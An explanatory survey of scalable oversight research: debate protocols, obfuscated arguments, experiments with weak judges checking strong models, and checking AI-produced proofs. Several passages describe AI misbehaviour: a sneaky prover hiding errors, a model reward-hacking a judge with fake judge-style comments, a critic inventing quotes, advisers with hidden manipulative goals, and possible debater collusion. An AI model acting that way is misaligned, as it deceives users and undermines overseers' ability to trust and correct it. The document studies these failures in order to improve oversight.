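When a question is formal, a checker can learn a surprising amount from a more capable source that he doesn't trust. Suppose a man who can't tell red from green has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims they are different colours. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he did. They repeat this 20 times. If the colours differ, she can answer correctly every time. If they don't, she has to guess, and her chance of being right all 20 times is about one in a million.

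This is an interactive proof, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover. The man becomes almost certain of a difference he can't see, because his friend can't predict the coin. Around 1990, Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time checker can confirm the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and, researchers believe, much more. One example is working out whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves.

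Shamir's method translates the whole computation into algebra, which doesn't work if some steps are human judgements. *How to Avoid Debate* gives single-prover methods for two special cases. In one, the result stays the same when a few judgements are wrong, and in the other, the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. Debate avoids the algebra by adding a second AI system.

### A debate about prime numbers

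Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proved in *AI safety via debate* that a polynomial-time judge can also use debate to decide any problem in PSPACE, if both debaters play optimally. Each extra turn lets the judge settle harder questions.

| What the judge hears | What the outcome shows if both debaters play perfectly | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether the judge can see that the claim is true | P |
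| An argument from Alice | Whether any argument for the claim passes the judge's check | NP |
| Alice's argument and Bob's reply | Whether Alice has an argument that Bob can't answer | Σ₂P |
| Alternating turns, up to a polynomial number | Whether Alice can answer everything Bob might come up with | PSPACE |

Board games have the same structure. White can force a win if White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another good move, and so on to the end. Any problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a game like this, in which Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. The judge only has to look at the end of the game.

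Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. In a small version of their example, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to divide the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts have to add up to seven. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong count, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way.

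| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True number | Her claims for the halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

Alice must now defend the claim that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3, and she loses. He has checked four small sums and one number, and still doesn't know how many primes there are. If Alice had given the right total and split it correctly, Bob would have had no false half to dispute. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the primes up to a trillion would take about 40 rounds.

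Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little a judge needs to read. In their version of debate, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one he thinks is wrong. If the computation has s simple logical steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For about a million steps, the judge needs 20 bits to learn which step Bob disputes and 3 to check it.

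Irving and colleagues call their results analogies and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They also worry that human judges may hold on to false beliefs. In one of their examples, the debaters argue about a very long proof in a branch of mathematics that the judge doesn't know. The judge can sometimes see that a statement follows from others without knowing what the words mean, just as anyone can see that Tim is a dax if all wugs are daxes and Tim is a wug. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy and think only experiments can show whether people judge such debates well.

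A debate may also settle the question correctly without controlling what else the judge learns from it, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns. For example, the judge might correctly decide that a drug lowers blood pressure, but conclude from a one-sided choice of true facts that it's safer than it is.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Unlike an optimal debater, who finds every flaw, a real debater may know that an argument is wrong but not where. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem in *Debate update*. They encountered it when people debated physics questions in front of human judges.

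Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number has factors without finding them, so he knows she is wrong. Alice then splits the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to know which. If he guesses a range, Alice splits it in two and makes the same claims again, and they continue until the judge can test a single possible factor. That candidate almost certainly doesn't divide the number, so Alice wins. Even with a number as small as 8051, which is 83 × 97, if Bob had to guess, he would need to land on 83 among the 88 numbers from 2 to 89.

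The judge can't just believe Bob when he insists there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, almost every step the judge checks turns out to be right.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would cause problems in practice, because Alice's argument looks so unlike an honest one. But they believe that for all the physics questions they studied, people can construct obfuscated arguments that look honest. To build one, the debater picks a related claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. She argues that this claim supports her answer, then defends the claim in the same way. She doesn't know which of her claims are false, so an opponent with the same knowledge can't tell either.

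This removes most of debate's apparent advantage. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only answers to problems in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a checker who can also toss coins. They also think experts often have good reason to be 90% sure of something but couldn't write out an argument a layperson could check, because their confidence comes partly from experience.

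### Prover-estimator debate

Debaters can avoid the problem by writing out the whole argument instead of arguing about one part of it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) showed how an honest debater with limited computing power can win such a debate. But writing out the whole argument can take far more work than following one path through it, as Alice and Bob did with the primes.

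Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the single path and let Bob be uncertain. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each of them is to be true.
3. Alice picks one and bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that claim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge.

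Suppose Alice's conclusion requires four smaller claims to be true, exactly one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each of them a 75% chance, and he can still give the conclusion no chance at all. If Alice bets that one of his estimates is too low, she gains 0.25 when the claim is true and loses 0.75 when it is false. Her average gain is

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

So she can't profit from a flaw she can't find herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average gain very small with not much more computing power than she has. Their bound on the computing power he needs grows so quickly with the number of smaller claims at each step that this number must be small. Going from three claims to six makes the bound about 1,000 times larger.

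An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, which means that small errors in the smaller claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong,

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose Alice's conclusion needs the support of a majority of 99 papers, and she claims that 66 support it. She would have to be wrong about at least 17 of the 66 for the conclusion to fail, so ρ is about 4. If she claims only 50, one mistake is enough and ρ is 50. A proof with 50 steps that all have to be right also has a ρ of 50.

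*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a simpler method. Bob can object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses. Otherwise he draws one of her smaller claims at random to dispute. If Alice is wrong about the 66 papers, each draw has at least a 26% chance of finding a bad one, and ten draws have about a 95% chance. With 50 papers, ten draws might have only an 18% chance. The 2025 method guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, but under the new method honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues also proved that no method that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better.

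The judge therefore still can't tell a correct argument that depends on every one of its many steps from an obfuscated one, so the rules reject both. This is safer than accepting both, but it means rejecting some correct arguments, just as sending back every program that might not halt means rejecting some that would. Proof assistants, programs that check formal proofs, can accept long chains of steps, but only if someone has written every step in a formal language. Barnes was impressed by the 2025 proof but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments, because she had asked how to tell them from honest ones.

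Bob also needs to know roughly what Alice knows. One of the researchers accepted in a discussion that a much stronger Alice might find arguments that Bob can't defend himself against. The proof was also hard to check. An early version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

### A checker who makes mistakes

Theoretical work on debate usually treats the person's judgements as correct by definition. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) allow for mistaken judgements. In their setup, a language model defends a claim and a person checks one detail of it in each round. A single failed check is enough to reject the claim.

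Let c be the chance that the person carries out a check correctly, and q the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. To catch a false claim, the person has to do the check properly and the check has to expose the flaw, which happens with probability c(1 − q). In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong. Over n rounds,

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ [1 − c(1 − q)]^n

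A true claim has to pass every round too. If a is the chance that an honest language model gives an adequate answer,

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (a × c)^n

The table gives the results when q is 1/2 and the model always answers adequately.

| Rounds | False claims accepted, at most (c = 95%) | True claims accepted, at least (c = 95%) | False claims accepted, at most (c = 99%) | True claims accepted, at least (c = 99%) |
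|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 95.0% | 50.5% | 99.0% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 77.4% | 3.3% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 0.16% | 59.9% | 0.11% | 90.4% |

A person who gets one check in twenty wrong can still become very good at stopping false claims by doing ten checks, but might also reject up to 40% of the true ones. Checking more carefully mainly reduces the number of true claims rejected.

Random checks can easily miss a flaw that only one of the possible checks would reveal. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 200 requirements, such as never putting a speaker in two rooms at once, and it breaks just one. An organizer who picks a requirement at random each time has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the problem with each check. Even if she never makes a mistake, she needs 598 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, whereas going through the whole list once would find it in at most 200.

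Some mathematical checks are much more sensitive to errors. To test whether two tables of numbers, A and B, multiply to give a third table C, a checker can choose a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. If C has even one wrong entry, the results differ at least half the time, however large the tables are. For tables with 100 rows and 100 columns, this takes about 30,000 steps, compared with a million multiplications to work out A × B directly.

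Zhang and colleagues compared five of these checks with one direct multiplication, assuming the same total effort from the person. Their targets were to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. The five checks met both targets, with bounds of 3.3% and 91.1%. Direct multiplication missed the first target, with bounds of 6.2% and 93.8%, because the person was too likely to make a mistake. But they assumed, rather than measured, how demanding each task was. When they halved the assumed difficulty of direct multiplication, it met both targets too.

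These bounds don't require the rounds to be independent, but c has to hold in every round, whatever happened in the earlier ones. A lasting misunderstanding violates this condition. Suppose 95% of reviewers do every check correctly, while the other 5% misunderstand the task and pass every claim. On average, 95% of checks are still correct, but after ten rounds false claims get through 5.1% of the time instead of 0.16%. Further rounds can't bring this below 5%, because the same 5% of reviewers would still pass every claim.

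## Experiments in which weaker judges check stronger systems

Zhang and colleagues had to assume how often a person makes mistakes when checking an AI system's answer, but experiments can measure this. Researchers usually start with questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. They give the judge access to a system that knows more or is more capable, and compare how often the judge is right with and without help. The help may be a conversation with the system, a debate between two copies of it, or criticism from another model.

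Researchers couldn't grade the results of an experiment that used questions only a superhuman system can answer, so they create a smaller gap between judge and system as a stand-in. Some hide a text from the judge, some have a small language model judge a larger one, and some have laypeople judge answers about law or medicine.

Each substitute leaves something out. Someone who hasn't read a story lacks facts that he would understand at once if he saw them. A small language model may have learned from much the same data as the large one, so its mistakes may not resemble a person's. Laypeople are less capable than the system, but human experts could still catch its errors. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) adds that researchers have often used school mathematics or questions about long texts, which arguably don't represent the difficult problems that will need human oversight. Failure in these experiments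 is a bad sign for harder cases, but a method that succeeds may still fail when the gap in capability is larger.

### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. They read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge couldn't read the story, but the debaters could show short passages from it, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges talked to a single consultant, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

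The scoring gave judges a reason to stop once they had learned enough. A judge who gave the right answer probability p after asking for t further rounds scored

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

A judge who stopped at 80% confidence in the right answer would score −0.32. If one more round raised that confidence to 90%, the score would improve to −0.15 − 0.05 = −0.20, so the round would be worth the 0.05 penalty. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies.

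In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and used both people and models as judges. A program again confirmed which quotes were genuine.

| Experiment | Judges | No help | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
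| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate brought human judges close to the 89% that people who could read the stories had scored on questions of this kind. To test the effect of more persuasive arguments, the researchers also had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model found most convincing. Judges of debates became more accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped debaters more when they defended the right answer. In consultancies, where nobody rebutted a persuasive consultant who was wrong, judges became less accurate.

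These results suggest that people can sometimes check a claim even if they start without the facts behind it. The judges lacked those facts, but the debaters had a reason to reveal them, and the judges could confirm and understand what they saw. Yudkowsky worries about facts that people wouldn't understand even if shown them, and a passage from a short story doesn't test that.

How well debate works also depends on the debaters' skill. In almost half of the human debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater, debate did no better than consultancy. These results are less encouraging than the theorems about debate, which assume that both sides play perfectly.

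### When the judge can see the whole problem

If debate helps only by revealing a hidden text, it will be less useful for checking a program or a proof that the judge can already read. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore also tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker language models as judges (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024). Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant had to defend a randomly chosen answer.

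That is an easy standard to beat, because a judge who always believed such a consultant would be right only half the time. It is harder to beat judges who answer the question themselves. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They report that in the 2024 study, debate didn't consistently beat this alternative when there was no hidden information.

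Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution. In debates, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. Unlike in most earlier experiments, neither the solver nor the critic had to defend a position it considered false.

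The researchers scored the judges with a measure called macro-F1 instead of relying on accuracy alone. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. If 80% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 80% of the time without catching a single mistake, but would score only 44% on macro-F1.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Problems the stronger model solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
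|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Visual puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

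Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mostly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic joined. It tended to summarize the critic's disagreement instead of testing it.

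The size of the gap in solving ability doesn't explain this pattern. The largest gap, 50 percentage points, was between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and debate worked well for that pair. This fits Christiano's view that people may be able to judge solutions they couldn't have found, and Leike's hope that an assistant can point out flaws for a weaker judge to confirm. But five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the visual puzzles are unusual because a judge can test a proposed pattern against the examples.

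A single criticism produced almost all of the improvement. Letting the two sides answer each other made no measurable difference, so developers who only want a second opinion on verifiable work could skip the full debate.

People often have an opinion before they start checking. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and recorded how far judges moved from their first answers. Carro and colleagues studied the same problem using 507 people and little-known scientific and technical developments. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim that depended on that belief.

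Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Accuracy after debate was still low. The debate percentages correspond to 92 judges, 53 of whom ended up right. If all 92 had tossed a coin, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time.

Combining the judges' answers worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped people and gave more weight to confident votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve the results. Judges' confidence was also a useful guide to their accuracy. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total.

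The same debates helped language models less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse, falling from 85.3% to 78.9%. The very small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than a coin toss. This is a concern for nested oversight, where each system in the chain has to judge arguments from a stronger one. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

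### Trusting an assistant that is usually right

A real assistant usually tries to give the right answer, so people have good reason to trust it, and it is hard to notice when they shouldn't. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, people who talked to an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant alone and substantially better than they did alone. This looked like good evidence that people can get reliable answers from a system they don't fully trust.

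Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer to the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the assistant is right on 70% of any group of questions. Together they will get

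30 + 0.7 × 70 = 79

right, which is better than either alone, although nobody has checked anything. This advantage disappears once the assistant knows everything the person knows.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which this strategy would be less useful. They gave 192 people questions about medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the assistant was usually but not always right. They answered 55% of the questions correctly by themselves and 71% after talking to the assistant. The assistant was right on 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

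Some participants also read arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. They did better when the assistant was wrong, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Kenton and colleagues found something similar in 2024 with models as judges. When the system chose which answer to defend, adding an opponent made judges more accurate if the system was wrong but less accurate if it was right.

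More time didn't solve the problem in a second experiment, in which 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by the assistant. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%, while the assistant's answers were again 75% right. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the assistant's answers, including the wrong ones.

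This is some of the best evidence for Wentworth's worry about clients who can't tell good expert work from bad. The assistant wasn't trying to mislead anyone, and human experts could have worked out the answers. But the participants weren't specialists, so the results apply more to ordinary users than to researchers checking work in their own field.

### Training a system to win approval

The participants in these experiments judged systems that hadn't been trained against them, whereas RLHF trains a system against its raters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wen and colleagues showing that this training can encourage convincing but factually flawed answers. Wentworth's argument about selecting documents by how good they look predicts this kind of failure.

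A model's work can become harder to check even when its training rewards only correct answers. In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct answers but not for explaining its steps clearly. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes assessing its solutions as they did assessing less optimized ones.

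OpenAI's researchers then trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. They repeated two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover learned to convince the verifier, sometimes with a correct solution and sometimes, in a "sneaky" role, with an incorrect one.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. A sneaky solution multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The remaining arithmetic was correct, so a hurried reader might miss the error. Each trick that worked became an example for the verifier's next round of training, so the prover had to find a new one. Training ended when the sneaky prover could no longer get wrong solutions past the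 verifier.

People could still assess the resulting solutions accurately, but the method improved correctness only half as much as training for right answers alone. Developers may have to accept less capable systems if they want the systems' work to stay checkable. The method also requires knowing which solutions are correct during training, so it can't start from problems that nobody can mark.

Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using the approval of a weaker, fixed judge model as the only reward. The researchers withheld the correct answers from training and used them only to track the model's accuracy. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. This is called reward hacking, because the model exploits mistakes in how its trainers reward it.

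The model learned some crude tricks, such as adding comments made to look as if the judge had written them. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every solution. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The researchers then trained the same model as both solver and critic and rewarded the critic when the judge rejected a solution. With the critic present, the judge stayed reliable much longer.

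| What determined the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The weaker judge's approval | 72.6% |
| The judge's approval after reading a criticism | 74.7% |
| The true answer | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the difference in accuracy between training on the judge's approval and training on true answers. The more important result is probably that accuracy didn't collapse afterwards. Developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training on the judge's approval.

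The critic also learned to fool the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers made the judge much weaker, the critic often invented quotes from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped in that case, although it had made no difference with the stronger judge. A program that confirms quotes, like the one Khan and colleagues used, might prevent invented quotes, but not misleading arguments built on genuine ones.

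Another result supports Christiano's claim that an AI system seeking approval may find it easier to do good work than to fake it convincingly. In some runs, the solver was instructed to give wrong answers. As training went on, it ignored the instructions and solved the problems, because that was an easier way to win approval. In runs without a critic, however, it later found the judge's weaknesses and learned to exploit them.

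### Students that outperform their teachers

Even a judge that makes many mistakes can help train a system more capable than itself. In 2023, Burns and colleagues found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers, including the wrong ones, can outperform the weaker model. This is called weak-to-strong generalization. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* suggests that it happens because the weaker model's answers draw out knowledge the strong model already has.

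Suppose a teacher adds numbers correctly 80% of the time and makes random mistakes the rest of the time. A student who already knows how to add may recognize that the examples are meant to show addition and learn to give correct sums, because the mistakes follow no pattern. But if the teacher always forgets to carry, the student may learn that mistake as part of the task. Human raters make consistent errors too, such as preferring confident answers.

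The approach differs from checking because nobody decides whether a particular answer from the student is right. If it works, developers get a better system, but they still need other evidence that it is better. Burns and colleagues could compare both models' answers with known answers, but developers couldn't do that for work that nobody can mark.

In a related method, easy-to-hard generalization, researchers train a model to evaluate solutions to easy problems and then use it to evaluate solutions to harder ones. This could help build a chain of overseers, but it assumes that evaluating is easier than producing, so it can't independently support Christiano's view.

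In a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a solver trained only on a weaker judge's approval reached 72.6% on new problems, though the judge could solve only 66.7% of them itself. The solver then got worse by exploiting the judge.

### Specialists and other models as checkers

The researchers who proposed dividing the checking by expertise also showed how to estimate a system's accuracy when each specialist can say only whether one option is correct. For each multiple-choice question, they pick an option at random and ask the specialist responsible for it. If the specialist rules it out, they record whether the system had chosen it.

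Suppose there are four options and the system avoids the rejected one on 90% of these questions. Each question has three wrong options, so a system that answers wrongly will pick the rejected one only a third of the time. The 10% of cases in which it did so therefore imply that it is wrong on about 30% of the questions. With K options,

estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × share of rejected options avoided − (K − 2)

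which gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%. At that accuracy, the researchers would need nearly four times as many of these partial labels as complete ones for an equally precise estimate.

The researchers tried the method on finance and medical questions and used the estimates to improve an AI system. But the method assumes that one of the options is right and that the specialists don't make mistakes, so it couldn't find a flaw in an open-ended research plan. It also can't identify which of a system's answers are wrong, only estimate how often the system is right.

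A second language model can provide a warning about a particular answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how surprising one model's answer was to another. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text given what came before. If the second model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_T to the T pieces of an answer, then

surprise = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T)

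An answer of two pieces with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.8 has a surprise of 1.25. If the second probability is 0.05 instead, the surprise rises to 5. In one example, a model confidently answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The correct year is 1941, and a second model gave a useful warning of the error by assigning 1942 a low probability.

On a broad test of knowledge, the second model's surprise score was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 73% of the time. The figure was 59% when using the first model's own uncertainty, and guessing would give 50%. The second model didn't have to be more capable than the first. A different model of about the same size could be enough, perhaps because it had learned different mistakes. This is some evidence that a varied group of AI systems could catch one another's errors.

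However, all the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and none was trying to avoid detection. On a set of trivia questions, a model's uncertainty about its own answer often worked as well as another model's surprise, or better. If both models have learned the same false claim, neither will be surprised by it. An original discovery could also surprise a model for the same reason a mistake does.

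### When the system tries to change people's minds

A system whose goal is to get people to make a bad decision can hide flaws, but it can also choose what to discuss and keep arguing until they agree. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people talked to AI advisers about hiring someone, investing money, choosing a business strategy and giving a program access to their files. Some of the advisers had hidden goals, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate. In conversations with these advisers, participants made the decision that served the hidden goal 65.4% of the time.

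That figure shows how often people accepted a bad outcome even though they had information that could have helped them avoid it, such as the job description and both candidates' profiles. It doesn't measure persuasion alone, because some people might have made the same decision without an adviser. The hidden goal was also more specific than in the mathematics experiments, where the system's only goal was to win approval.

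Wachowiak and colleagues then added a second model, called a warden, which read the conversation and privately warned the participant when it suspected manipulation. It couldn't block the adviser's messages. With the warden, the share of decisions that went the dishonest adviser's way fell to 30.4%. The warden was less capable than the adviser, and weaker wardens also helped in simulated conversations between AI systems. This gives some support to the view that people can check somewhat more capable systems with help, because a helper may recognize manipulation without being as good at manipulating people as the adviser is.

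Unlike the chess players, who had to work out which advisers were lying, these participants could assume the warden was on their side. The warden still made mistakes. When the adviser was honest, warnings reduced the share of participants who made the recommended decision by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. In the investment task, it made some people suspicious of an honest adviser who recommended the fund with the best expected return.

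## Checking AI mathematics, software and research in practice

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell when a judge was wrong. Mathematicians, programmers and scientists now have to check AI work whose quality nobody knows in advance. Mathematicians are in the best position, because a computer can check a proof if someone writes it in a formal language.

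### How a proof assistant checks a proof

To prove in Lean, a proof assistant, that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first has to define "even", for example by saying that n is even if n = k + k for some whole number k. The proof starts with two even numbers, a = k + k and b = m + m, and rearranges their sum:

a + b = (k + k) + (m + m) = (k + m) + (k + m)

So a + b is also a number added to itself. A human reader would accept this at a glance, but Lean needs a rule for every change in the order of the additions. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks that the rules allow each step. The check is the same whether a professor or an AI system wrote the proof. Kempe's proof would have failed it, since no rule shows that his two swaps together leave the colouring valid.

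In Lean, a person can write "sorry" in place of an unfinished part of a proof, and Lean warns that the proof is incomplete. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten problems in mathematics and computer science, each open for at least ten years. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it helped to put the proofs into Lean and takes responsibility for their correctness. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry" and took this to mean that every step was verified. A careful reader would also check the axioms, the statements that a proof assumes, because a false axiom can be used to prove anything. Lean can list them, so this takes little time.

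People still have to check that the formal statement matches what its author meant, as Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* points out. Suppose someone writes Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) in Lean but types "or" instead of "and", so that only one of the two numbers has to be prime. Lean would accept a very short proof, because any even number n above 2 equals 2 + (n − 2), and 2 is prime. The proof would be correct, but it wouldn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

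Anyone who understands the conjecture can spot the wrong word, even if they can't prove anything about primes. The check is harder when a statement depends on dozens of definitions, any of which may contain a mistake. Some of Lean's conventions can also give a familiar formula an unexpected meaning. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers. If an AI system wrote both the statements and the proofs, and developers rewarded it whenever Lean accepted its work, training could favour statements that are easier to prove than the intended ones.

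### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians didn't know whether the equations can break down, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI said its AI had found one. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports the company's statement that the work took 10,000 agents 88 hours.

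At first, nobody outside OpenAI could check its claim to have solved Navier-Stokes. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company had announced the result on a call with journalists, while the mathematicians it was in dispute with had published machine-checkable proofs. Two weeks later, mathematicians had a 166-page manuscript from OpenAI and believed it to be correct, but had learned very little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that the paper "is not written for humans". He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

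The experts' opinion is good evidence that the proof is right, though two weeks is a short time. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it considers awarding the prize, partly because errors can take that long to find.

This case also shows that people can check a proof without gaining much understanding from it. That hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it would matter more if an AI system offered a long proof that a training method is safe under certain assumptions. Readers might confirm every step and still not understand the argument well enough to notice which assumption fails in practice.

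Mathematicians had already seen some of this in First Proof, a challenge that tests AI systems on research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that it is hard to establish whether answers to such problems are correct without expert review. Experts graded the AI systems' proofs, and Harvard FAS reports that a few were correct and very different from the human authors' proofs. Others were correct but strange or clunky. The graders thought some answers needed minor revisions before publication to fix mathematical errors or inadequate citations.

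### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results from an unreleased model. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI has put "many" of the proofs into Lean and plans to add more, but Business Standard doesn't give the share. Mathematicians have to check the others by reading them. At two weeks per manuscript, one referee would need nearly 28 years to read all 722.

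Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* noted that mathematicians still had to assess the results. Results with Lean proofs take much less work to assess, since readers can concentrate on the statement and on whether the result is new and interesting.

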